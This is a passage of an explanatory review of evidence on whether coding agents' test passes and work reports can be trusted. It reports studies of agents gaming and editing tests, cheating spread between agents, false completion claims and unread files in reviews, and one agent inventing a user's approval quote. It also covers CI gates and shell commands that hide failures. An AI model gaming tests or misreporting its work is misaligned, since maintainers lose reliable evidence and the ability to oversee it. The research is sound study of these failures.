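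All 11 runs got near-perfect scores whether or not the library produced the program's behaviour, so the score was no evidence that the agent had built what the researchers asked for. Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating. The tests were correct, and a proper library would have passed them all, but none checked which part of the program produced the behaviour.

The agents without access built real but incomplete libraries. They delivered no demo, so the researchers wrote a small application around each library by hand and used it to test the library. An empty library would have failed these tests. The same method would probably have exposed the bypassed libraries too, but it would have required writing another application for every run.

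The study covered only 18 runs of one task, which is enough to show that this can happen but not how often. The instructions without the warning also left out some other guidance, so the warning alone may not explain the difference between the two conditions with access. Access also seems to have taken the place of other testing. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without access and none in its six runs with access.

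*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as a database's commands for joining tables and for grouping rows. Hidden tests combined these features in ways the specification required. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones, by roughly 43–48 percentage points for Claude Code. The largest gap was 21 points on programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs of over 25,000.

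Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, which usually means earning a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. The term fits at least one of the programs, a "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. However, *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. An agent may have built every feature in good faith and failed to make them work together, and the visible tests would overstate the program's quality in that case too.

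### Tests that correct code must fail

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates deliberate shortcuts from honest mistakes by giving agents tests that contradict the written requirement. In the shop example, the request would specify free shipping from 50 euros, while a test would require a fee on an order of exactly 50. Correct code must fail that test, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of zero and proves that the agent violated the requirement.

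The researchers had a language model alter the tests of SWE-bench and of LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. One version of each task has a single wrong expected value, and the other has a new assertion that contradicts an existing one. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered task that the developers' fix or an empty patch could pass. They instructed agents not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the requirement.

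GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong value, but only 2.9% of the short problems with the same kind of error. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory assertions, GPT-5 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. Some agents changed the tests despite the instructions, and others wrote code that satisfied the tests without meeting the requirement.

These rates describe an artificial dilemma and are not estimates for ordinary projects, where most tests agree with the requirement. The dilemma does occur, though. When OpenAI's engineers audited SWE-bench Verified, they found tests that checked for things the task description never mentioned.

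Instructions made a large difference. On the short problems with contradictory assertions, GPT-5's rate was 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. OpenAI's o3 still had a rate of 33% under the same strict instructions. Letting agents stop and flag a task for a person also helped. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this option lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

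Models from 2026 vary widely in how often they cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on impossible coding problems at a rate of 37.5%, or 20.0% when instructed not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 45.0% without the instruction and 37.5% with it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR found more cheating in that model than in any other publicly tested one. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and it considers neither figure reliable.

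*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 passing benchmark runs and found that later models cheated less. On SWE-bench Pro, the audit confirmed violations on 73% of the compared tasks for Claude Fable 5 and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. Many of these violations involved finding the reference solution rather than tampering with tests, and the models did not all run under the same conditions. Fable 5.1 also passed 13 fewer of the tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13, so some of the older model's apparent ability came from cheating. The improvement may not extend to other kinds of work, since *CheatBench* (2026), which also covers mathematics and office tasks, still finds that frontier models have a high propensity to cheat.

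### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each contained a faulty test. As in ImpossibleBench, an agent could pass that test only by breaking the rules. When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them broke the rules to pass it.

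Each agent on a team could open a record of its teammates' previous submissions, which were marked "accepted" if the code had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat more, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

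Agents seem to treat the accepted label as permission to cheat. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A sentence stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted led agents working alone, with no example to copy, to cheat in 30 of 68 cases. But a recorded cheat also gives agents a method that works even if it was rejected. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated.

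Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came before the cheat was accepted. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings. Once the cheat was recorded as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating carried over more within a single conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second 70% of the time, compared with 32% when the record for the first problem was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so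 starting a new conversation for each task may reduce the carry-over.

In most of these experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every problem had a faulty test, so the rates are a poor guide to how often cheating starts in practice. They still matter when interpreting several passes together, because passes from agents that have seen one another's accepted work are not independent evidence.

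### Four agents on ordinary tasks

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, found much less to worry about when the tasks were possible. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model worked on up to 20 small web applications, each with a task in three steps. Over 504 steps, a program looked for three signs of tampering:

- The agent removed assertion lines from an existing test file.
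- It added a marker that tells the test runner to skip a test.
- Its version of the project passed while the original tests failed.

The program flagged 45 steps, all because they removed assertions, for a total of 101 lines. It found no added skip markers and no case in which the agent's version passed while the original tests failed. Removing an assertion can be a legitimate update, and these results don't indicate that the agents removed any to hide a failure.

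This is good evidence that agents don't routinely tamper with tests, but the conditions gave them little reason to. The applications had only 57–123 lines in their main file, and without a special rules file in the project, the agents passed 98.2% of the hidden tests. ImpossibleBench tests agents at the opposite extreme, where honest work always fails. The 504 steps come from 168 three-step runs. Even if those runs were independent, finding no cases among them would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 2% per run.

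### What it costs to protect the tests

Held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it works, restore much of the lost evidence. In the earlier example, all 1,000 patches pass the visible test and 74% are correct. If a held-out test had the original pass rates, 95% for correct patches and 30% for faulty ones, a patch that passed it would have a 90% chance of being correct. The gain could be smaller in practice because the remaining faults may be harder to find than the original ones.

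Writing these extra tests takes work. The SpecBench tasks have an average of 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones, and each task needed a complete working program to show that both sets could pass. Hiding every test also deprives the agent of useful feedback. When Zhong and colleagues did this, agents solved fewer of the original tasks. Passes on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but this doesn't mean that the agents had become more honest, because an agent can hardly fit its code to a wrong answer it has never seen.

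A test is also no longer held out once the agent receives its results. The agents that bypassed their libraries had seen only test names and results. If a team tells the agent about a hidden test failure and asks it to try again, the team needs new tests to judge the next version. Keeping tests secret also takes continuing work. When Luo and colleagues repaired benchmark tasks, they found that closing one route to protected information could leave another open, so they ran new agents on each repaired task and audited the runs that passed.

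Hidden tests can also reflect their author's interpretation of the task. In Dhuri's study, the rules file told agents to make certain requests safe to repeat by requiring a unique key from the caller. Codex CLI required the key in parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it. The hidden tests never sent a key, and Codex's score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores fell by less than 2.5 points or not at all. Dhuri considers Codex's interpretation defensible.

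Making test files read-only is less disruptive and lets the agent keep getting feedback from the tests. Zhong and colleagues found that it preserved performance on the original tasks and was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Read-only files can't stop an agent from writing code that satisfies only the tests. A complete lock would also obstruct ordinary work. Dhuri's agents edited test files in 445 of the 504 steps, mostly because the tasks asked for new tests. A more practical rule is to let agents add test files while CI runs the existing ones from a protected copy.

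Existing tests sometimes have to change. If a shop raises its free-shipping threshold to 60 euros, the assertion that a 50-euro order ships free must go. If the policy hasn't changed, deleting that assertion hides a bug. Someone who knows the policy has to decide whether the change is right, which is a reason to review changes to existing tests separately from the rest of the patch. In Dhuri's study, reviewing every step that touched a test file would have meant 445 reviews, compared with 45 for only the flagged steps. Reviewing only those 45 would miss weak new tests and changes to the CI configuration that stop a test from running.

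## Work reports compared with the execution record

A developer who has delegated a task often learns the test results only from the agent's work report. If the report is wrong, sound tests that nobody has tampered with are little help. Suppose the online shop's agent has fixed the free-shipping rule and has 31 tests to run. Its report could mislead the maintainer in at least five ways:

- The agent writes "all 31 tests pass" without having run any.
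- It runs them all, two refund tests fail, and it mentions only the passes. Repeating an unreliable test until it passes, then reporting only the last run, has the same effect.
- It runs only the tests of shipping fees and writes "all tests pass".
- All 31 tests pass, then the agent reorganises the code and reports the earlier result as if it applied to the final version.
- It tests the fee function alone and reports that customers now get free shipping, although the checkout page calculates the fee somewhere else.

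A complete execution record would contradict most of these reports, but not the claim about customers, because that test did pass and the agent drew the wrong conclusion from it. An agent could make any of the five reports without intending to deceive, and researchers who study such reports mostly compare statements with records and leave motives aside.

### False claims in real coding sessions

The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which uses real sessions from a public collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Open-source developers contribute by installing a tool that logs their conversations with coding agents, along with the agents' commands and the output. The collection now holds almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Claude Code.

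Yang and colleagues studied false claims by starting from cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They compared each disputed claim with the session's record, classified 339, and set aside another 56 because the record didn't establish what had happened.

The researchers could not tell how common false claims were from the claims that users challenged, so they also drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each session that contained any. After they removed reports that were out of scope or unclear, 435 remained. One researcher checked the claims against the record, and another verified the judgments. They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it clearly went further than the record supported. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

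Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. These figures cover every kind of claim about the work, including how many files the agent changed and why a bug occurred, so they don't show how many reports made a false statement about tests. The true share of reports with unfaithful claims could be higher, because the researchers counted a report as having none when they couldn't resolve its doubtful claims. The developers were early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and others may use agents differently.

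The 339 challenged claims fall into four categories, with a few claims in more than one:

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the change to a branch that the requested pull request didn't use |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14 |
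| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for silent playback, though nothing it had observed singled out that component |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

These shares depend on what users notice. Users soon find out that a new feature doesn't work when they try it, but they may never find out that a test didn't run. False claims about tests could therefore be more common than the table suggests.

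One of the misreported observations involved Biome, a program that checks JavaScript code for errors and inconsistent formatting. The agent filtered Biome's output to keep only lines containing the word "Checked". It saw "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." That line shows only that Biome had examined the files and changed none of them. Biome can print the same summary after listing problems, and the filter would have removed that list. A later check found a formatting error.

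In another session, a plugin for the coding agent OpenCode hung at startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and started it outside OpenCode, with a mock client in place of the real services. Initialisation finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally". The user tried it at once, and it still hung. The agent had run a real test and reported the result correctly, but it wrongly treated a start outside OpenCode as evidence that the plugin would start inside it. Yang and colleagues counted 56 claims of this kind, in which an agent took an intermediate step or a limited check as proof that a feature worked.

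In 12 claims, an agent credited work or results to the wrong version. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but its output showed an older commit, and the new version had not yet started.

### What happens after a user objects

After a user challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were 3 turns and 5.57 minutes, so a minority of long cases raised the averages. The minutes exclude the time users spent reading replies and trying the software, but include finishing the missing work, which would have taken time even after an accurate report. For example, the agent that reported "Done" still had to get its change into the right pull request.

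Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably about the broken software rather than the report.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, but it counted only problems that developers raised. It used a language model to search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, partly drawn from SWE-chat, for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. It found 16,118 such episodes. In 22.58% of them, or about 3,600, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early.

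That is roughly one episode for every six sessions, whereas Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in more than one report in three. One would expect such a gap if developers overlook many false claims or don't think them worth an objection. But the two studies cover different sets of sessions, so the gap doesn't measure how many false claims go unchallenged. Among episodes of all kinds that visibly ended in a resolution, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3%.

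Misreporting grew as a share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but this is weak evidence that agents became less truthful. Episodes of all kinds became less frequent per user turn over the same period. Misreporting also made up a larger share of episodes in command-line tools than in code editors, and command-line sessions became more common in the later months. Within command-line sessions or editor sessions alone, the rise is not statistically significant.

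An unchallenged claim can also mislead other agents. An agent that resumes a task may read the previous agent's report instead of the log, and a main agent often relies on summaries from subagents, which it delegates parts of a task to.

### Claims about code and tests that never ran

Inventing a test run seems to be much rarer than overstatement. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and coding tool six small tasks, three times each, and compared the final messages with the command logs. Parikh counted three faults together: claiming that tests pass without having run any, executing a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files while saying almost nothing. Gemini CLI committed one of these in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the 14 combinations never did.

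The count combines three faults, so it sets only an upper limit on invented test results in these runs. There were also few runs, and an agent with no faults in 18 could still have a true fault rate of around 15%. Parikh found that agents were similarly unlikely to take a shortcut that only made the work look finished and then report the job as done.

Agents made more claims about untested code on longer tasks. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, such as one that repairs bugs or translates scientific documents. They compared 61 final reports with the agents' execution records and counted a claim as unsupported only if the record contradicted it, so failing the benchmark's hidden cases was not enough.

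| Type of final report | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claims completion, new agent | 23 | 6 |
| Claims completion, improved agent | 17 | 3 |
| Admits partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

In this small sample, admissions of failure were reliable, but more than a fifth of the claims of completion were false. In four of the six false reports about new agents, the code said to work had never been run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. The last edit may have been harmless, but neither the agent nor the user could know that without running the program again.

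Agents also reported results selectively. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved an agent's average score on the example tasks and noted while working that four individual scores had dropped, one of them from 99 to 5, but its final report left out all four drops. Agents can also mention a failure and explain it away without checking, as they usually did in *FeatureArc*.

A report can accurately describe an agent's work but not the version that was delivered. GPT-5.5 described improvements from its fourth attempt, but the benchmark kept the third because it automatically selects the version with the highest score on the example tasks. A similar mismatch could happen in an ordinary project if a maintainer merges an earlier commit but reads the report on a later one.

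### Reviews that left files unread

*OverclaimBench*, a benchmark from September 2026, measures whether agents read the files they were asked to review, not whether they ran tests. It is still relevant because an agent that reads half the files and reports a full review overstates its work in the same way as one that runs half the tests and reports a full run.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes how 12 models worked on five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files for a task fit within each model's context window. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's commands.

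Even by this lenient standard, 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%) left at least one file unread. The agents' reports on those 774 runs were as follows:

| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the reports in the top two rows misleading, which gives a total of 80.4%. Someone who considers silence less serious than a false statement might prefer the 52.8% figure, which counts only false claims of completeness. Claude Opus 5 made such claims in 59% of its incomplete reviews and mentioned the gap in the rest. Grok 4.6 made them in only about 10% of its incomplete reviews, but said nothing about the gap in 66%.

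The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but their users had a reason to check further.

Requiring agents to use subagents led to more complete reviews, but when reviews were still incomplete, 83–100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model. These rates probably don't apply to ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues designed large, interconnected sets of files after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

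### What the developers measure

AI companies now test for false completion claims before they release a model, and publish the results in documents called system cards. The "Coding Deception" evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often a model's final message on a coding task is misleading, for instance because it reports an action or a check that the model didn't complete. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times that of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke misleading messages and left out the standard instructions that discourage them in its products, so the comparison between models is more useful than the rates themselves.

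Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model. It reports that, in an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Anthropic also found that the model was less honest than recent Claude models when instructed to assert something false that it judged fairly harmless.

Each company evaluates its own models, and the two use different tests, so their results can't be compared. Still, the results suggest that rates measured on earlier models, including those in *OverclaimBench*, may be too high for newer ones.

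One possible cause of false claims is that training rewards reports that look successful. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by its earlier o3 model, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the *OverclaimBench* runs in which they had left files unread. The training evidently didn't teach them to admit when they had left a feasible task unfinished.

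### Tying each claim to a run

A simple remedy is to require every claim about tests to cite the command, the exact code version it ran on, and the exit status. Yang and colleagues propose more broadly that a claim that work is complete should also name the conditions of the check and whatever remains unverified. For the OpenCode plugin, the agent would have reported that initialisation worked with a mock client and that startup in OpenCode still needed checking. The researchers haven't yet tested whether such reports improve developers' decisions.

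The table applies the simple remedy to the five misleading reports about the online shop.

| Misleading report | What the citation reveals | What the maintainer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| No test ran | The agent has no command to cite | Assurance that the agent didn't invent one |
| Failures left out | Nothing, if the agent cites only passing runs | A list of every run |
| A few tests presented as all of them | The command selects only the shipping tests | Knowledge of what the full set contains |
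| Result from an earlier version | The versions don't match | A new run on the final code |
| Partial check presented as proof | Nothing, because every detail is correct | A comparison of the check with the requirement |

An agent that writes its own citations can make them up. During internal use at Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval for a deletion and supplied a quotation the user had never written. Such incidents were very rare, but they are a good reason to have the software that runs the commands fill in the citation.

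Even a report that cites the execution record correctly can mislead readers. In the Biome case, a reader who saw the full command would have noticed the filter, but the exit status might have come from the filter rather than Biome. An honest agent can also repeat a false result from a faulty log, as can happen when a release script approves checks that never ran.

Citing the command, version and exit status would probably catch only a small part of the problem. Of the 339 challenged claims, 21 misreported the outcome of a check, 13 misreported which actions the agent had taken or when, and 12 confused versions. These are the errors that such a citation is most likely to reveal, and together they make up at most 14% of the claims. Most of the other claims were about whether the work was complete or would behave as promised. In one database project, two tests passed and the agent reported "All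 tasks complete", but the code skipped a required step for tables that already had a certain kind of key. Citing those tests would have been accurate and would have made the report more convincing.

### Checking reports automatically

Finding errors of that kind requires reading the record and judging what it supports. Yang and colleagues built a program, FaithDetector, that uses GPT-6 Astra to do this. The program receives a report and the session's record up to that point, picks out the claims that can be checked, and compares each with the record. Its instructions draw on the four categories of unfaithful claims.

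In the randomly chosen reports, 90.93% of the claims that FaithDetector flagged were unfaithful (its precision), and it caught 86.98% of all unfaithful claims (its recall). When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, its precision was 78.75% and its recall was 59.71%.

These percentages imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector raised 463 alarms, of which 42 were false, and missed 63 unfaithful claims. When it raised no alarm, the chance that a claim was unfaithful fell from about 21% to 3%. That is far stronger evidence than a final pass on an agent's own tests, which barely changed the odds that its code was correct. But it is only evidence that the claim matches the record, and a claim can match the record and still be wrong about the software if nobody ran the check that would have exposed the fault.

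The figures may also somewhat overstate FaithDetector's accuracy. Yang and colleagues left out claims they couldn't resolve from the record, which are presumably the hardest to judge, and they acknowledge that their judgments may share errors with the detector's. Some of the false alarms occur because the detector is too strict. One agent reported that installing a project's packages had created a file listing their exact versions. The researchers accepted the claim because the file hadn't existed before and the installation had succeeded. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't checked that the file was there.

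A detector like this could check a report before the developer sees it. Using its verdicts to train agents is riskier, because an agent might learn to write false claims that the detector misses, or to claim very little. One agent in the study reported adding a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation, in seven places, but one of the seven was unfinished. The agent could have avoided the false claim by not mentioning the tooltips, but then the user would not have learned about the ones that worked. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious, to see whether the accurate report scores highest.

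## A release gate that passed on checks it never ran

A work report can match the execution record and still be wrong, because the software that writes the record may have counted a check as passed without running it. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that did this for about two weeks. A release gate is an automated step that blocks a new version of a program unless a set of checks passes. The case involved no coding agent, but an agent that reports "all checks passed" often relies on such a gate.

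This is one author's account of an anonymised system, so outsiders can't inspect the gate, but the faulty logic is simple enough to check on paper.

### How an empty set of results became a pass

The system stores time-stamped readings and runs detectors that look for certain conditions in them. One part of the gate had two checks that a detector stayed silent when it should. Another part had eight checks for inconsistent results. On the run that Jeon examined, one of the databases had not been set up. The first part ran neither of its checks, and the second ran six of its eight. The gate still reported PASS, and it took only 48 seconds because much of the work was skipped.

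Two rules decided the result. Simplified, they worked like this:

```
results = results of all cases that produced one

# Rule 1: false alarms
violations = number of failures in results
if violations == 0: PASS

# Rule 2: inconsistencies
consistent = True if every result is consistent,
             False if any is not,
             NO_ANSWER if there are no results
if consistent != False: PASS
```

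The first line drops every case that could not run. For the false-alarm checks, this left an empty list with no failures in it, so rule 1 passed. The six remaining consistency checks found nothing wrong, so rule 2 passed. Rule 2 would also have passed with no results, because "no answer" is not equal to "false".

In logic, a statement about every member of an empty set is true, since no member contradicts it. Programming languages follow the same convention. In Python, `all([])`, which checks whether everything in an empty list is true, returns `True`. This is harmless if the program has already checked that the list is complete, but this gate never compared the number of results with the number of cases.

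Other parts of the system had let the problem through before it reached the gate. The startup process waited for one database to be ready but not the other. The data-loading script caught the resulting error, printed a warning and continued. Each affected case was then accurately marked "unavailable". Each of these choices is defensible on its own, and many programs handle errors this way.

### The third verdict

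Jeon describes a repair that added an expected count and a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release just as a failure does:

```
expected = number of cases in the definitions

if results contain a violation: FAIL
else if expected == 0 or number of results < expected:
    UNABLE TO DETERMINE
else: PASS
```

For a part with eight checks, the old and new rules compare as follows:

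| Checks that ran | Violations found | Old rules | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | Fail | Fail |
| 6 of 8 | 0 | Pass | Unable to determine |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | Pass | Unable to determine |

The next build failed because only six of the eight checks ran, although the gate had been passing builds with the same six for two weeks. It passed again only when all eight ran. Six of the eleven tests written for the repaired rule failed on the old code, each because the old code passed a run with no results. Jeon therefore recommends testing every gate with an input in which nothing runs, since a test in which all the checks work would never reveal the fault.

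The expected count comes from the case definitions, so it rises when someone adds a case and falls when someone deletes one. If a coding agent can edit the tests, the count should come from a copy that the agent can't change. The stricter rule switches on automatically only in CI, to avoid breaking offline work, so someone who runs the gate on their own machine may still get a pass with checks missing.

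A gate with a third verdict also needs a rule for who acts on it. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) base that rule on file ownership. If a file is missing or unreadable and the agent was responsible for it, the agent's work has failed and the agent should try again. If the agent was forbidden to touch the file, the checker is broken and another attempt won't help. Under this rule, a missing test file that the agent was supposed to write counts against the agent, while a missing database like the one in Jeon's case does not.

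Ensuring that every check runs doesn't make the checks any better. One detector in Jeon's system was firing by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points. If it had stopped firing, the repaired gate would still have passed, because the gate confirmed that the detectors ran, not that each one found what it should.

### The same fault in other systems

Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for gates that pass when the thing they are supposed to check is absent. They found 47 in 57 agent loops they had written, all of which had been released and reviewed. One gate was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of known sources, so it passed a citation to a made-up source without examining it. The count comes from one group's code, so it is weak evidence of how common such gates are elsewhere.

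Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to prevent it. While writing the paper, Jeon used a program to scan files for identifying details before each commit. The program skipped certain files, and when it skipped every file, it reported zero violations and returned exit status zero.

Skipped checks do the most damage when they fall mainly on broken builds. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, studied an AI agent that builds interactive programs on request. Automated checks load each program in a browser and test it, but if the system classifies a program as unsafe to probe, it skips most of the checks and records them as passes. Xu counted a build as broken if an AI judge rejected it or a user complained, and found that the system had skipped checks on 144 of 895 broken builds (16.1%) and on only 1 of 972 acceptable ones.

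This means that even a perfect version of one of the skipped checks would catch at most about 84% of the broken builds, because the other 16% pass without being examined. A pass from a perfect check should prove that a build is acceptable, but here it would be only about six times as likely for an acceptable build as for a broken one. The skip itself was much stronger evidence, since 144 of the 145 skipped builds were broken, but the system lost that evidence by recording a pass. Xu recommends recording three outcomes for each check: it found a problem, it ran and found none, or it didn't run.

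The data come from a single system over a short period, and the four samples behind the totals may overlap. But all four showed nearly the same pattern, with 15.6–16.6% of broken builds skipped, compared with at most 0.3% of acceptable ones. It also makes sense that a badly broken program is harder to test.

Sometimes a check does run and fail, but the project has chosen to ignore the failure. *Noise and Heterogeneity in Historical Build Data* (Gallaba, Macho and colleagues, 2018) studied 1,276 open-source projects that used Travis CI, then the most popular CI service on GitHub. A Travis CI build can have several jobs, such as one for each supported version of a programming language, and the `allow_failure` setting keeps a failed job from failing the build. Of 496,240 passing builds, 59,904 (12%) contained at least one ignored failure. In half of those 59,904 builds, at least a quarter of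 the jobs had failed and been ignored.

This setting can be useful. One project allowed 33 of its 38 jobs to fail while it added support for more versions of Ruby, and removed the setting once those jobs passed. But another project left it on for its entire five-year history, and 23 projects had it on in every build. The 12% is therefore not an estimate of how many passing builds were broken, but it is a reason to check which jobs were allowed to fail in a green build.

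### Exit statuses that hide a failure

In Jeon's gate, the rules themselves were wrong. A test runner can also report a failure correctly, only for the next command to hide it. The most common way is probably to shorten the output:

```
pytest tests/ifds | tail -n 20
```

The vertical bar, or pipe, sends pytest's output to `tail`, which prints the last 20 lines and whose exit status, normally zero, replaces pytest's.

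In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code whose instructions for agents named a test folder that no longer existed. Two Claude models, working in Claude Code, fixed planted bugs in 80 runs with these outdated instructions. In 64 of those runs, at least one test command ran no tests. Claude Code marked none of these commands as an error because the agent had piped the output through `tail` or a similar command.

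For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check after the fix ran no tests in 19 of 40 runs. This never happened with corrected instructions. Claude Haiku 5.5 often made the problem worse by adding `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages. Nearly all the agents detected the problem and ran real tests within a few more steps, and they fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs. The false success mostly caused extra work here, but a program that reads only the exit status would accept it as a pass.

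The usual remedy is to put `set -o pipefail` at the start of the script, so that a failure anywhere in a pipe makes the whole line fail. Atlassian's *Pipelines builds succeeds even on command failure* recommends this for its own CI service. Open edX's *GitHub Actions Best Practices* warns that GitHub's CI service runs scripts in bash by default but turns on `pipefail` only if the project explicitly asks for bash. Teams can easily assume the option is on when it isn't. In *Future steps still running after previous ones failed*, a thread on GitHub's forum, a developer asks why a step passed even though its script didn't exist. The log in the reply shows that bash had started without the option.

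Developers can also force a success on purpose:

```
pytest || true
```

The second half runs only if pytest fails, and it always returns zero. A bash script can get a similar result with `set +e`, which lets it continue after a failed command, so a later command can determine the final status. GitHub's setting for this is `continue-on-error: true`. In *Skipping a GitHub Actions step without failing*, Willison uses it for a step that downloads the previous copy of a database, because the rest of the job can run without that copy. With the same setting on a test step, failing tests would not fail the job.

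### Filters that select no tests

Developers and agents often run only the tests whose names match a word. Suppose the online shop's agent wants the shipping tests but types "shiping". What happens next depends on the test runner:

| Command | Tests run | Exit status |
|---|---|---|
| `pytest -k shiping` | 0 | 5 |
| `go test -run Shiping` | 0 | 0 |

According to pytest's *Exit codes*, pytest returns 0 if all the collected tests passed, 1 if some failed, 4 if the command was invalid, and 5 if it collected no tests. The misspelling therefore counts as a failure, unless pytest's output is piped to another command whose exit code replaces the 5.

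The test runner for the Go programming language treats the same mistake as a success. It prints "ok" followed by "[no tests to run]", and Go's own tests require that output. In Go proposal 64500, a developer argues that such a run should fail because someone who asks for a particular test presumably expects it to exist. The developer adds that the warning is easy to miss and that code editors and other tools may drop it.

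Sometimes an empty run is legitimate, for example when a new project has no tests yet. Cypress, a tool for testing websites, normally fails in this case, but its `--pass-with-no-tests` option makes it return zero, the exit code for success. With this option, the empty run produces only a message in the terminal and doesn't appear in Cypress's online record of test runs.

No exit status in the table reveals a filter that selects too few tests. If the shop has 31 tests and the filter matches two, both runners return zero when those two pass, and only the count of tests run shows that the other 29 didn't run.

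### Skipped jobs that count as success

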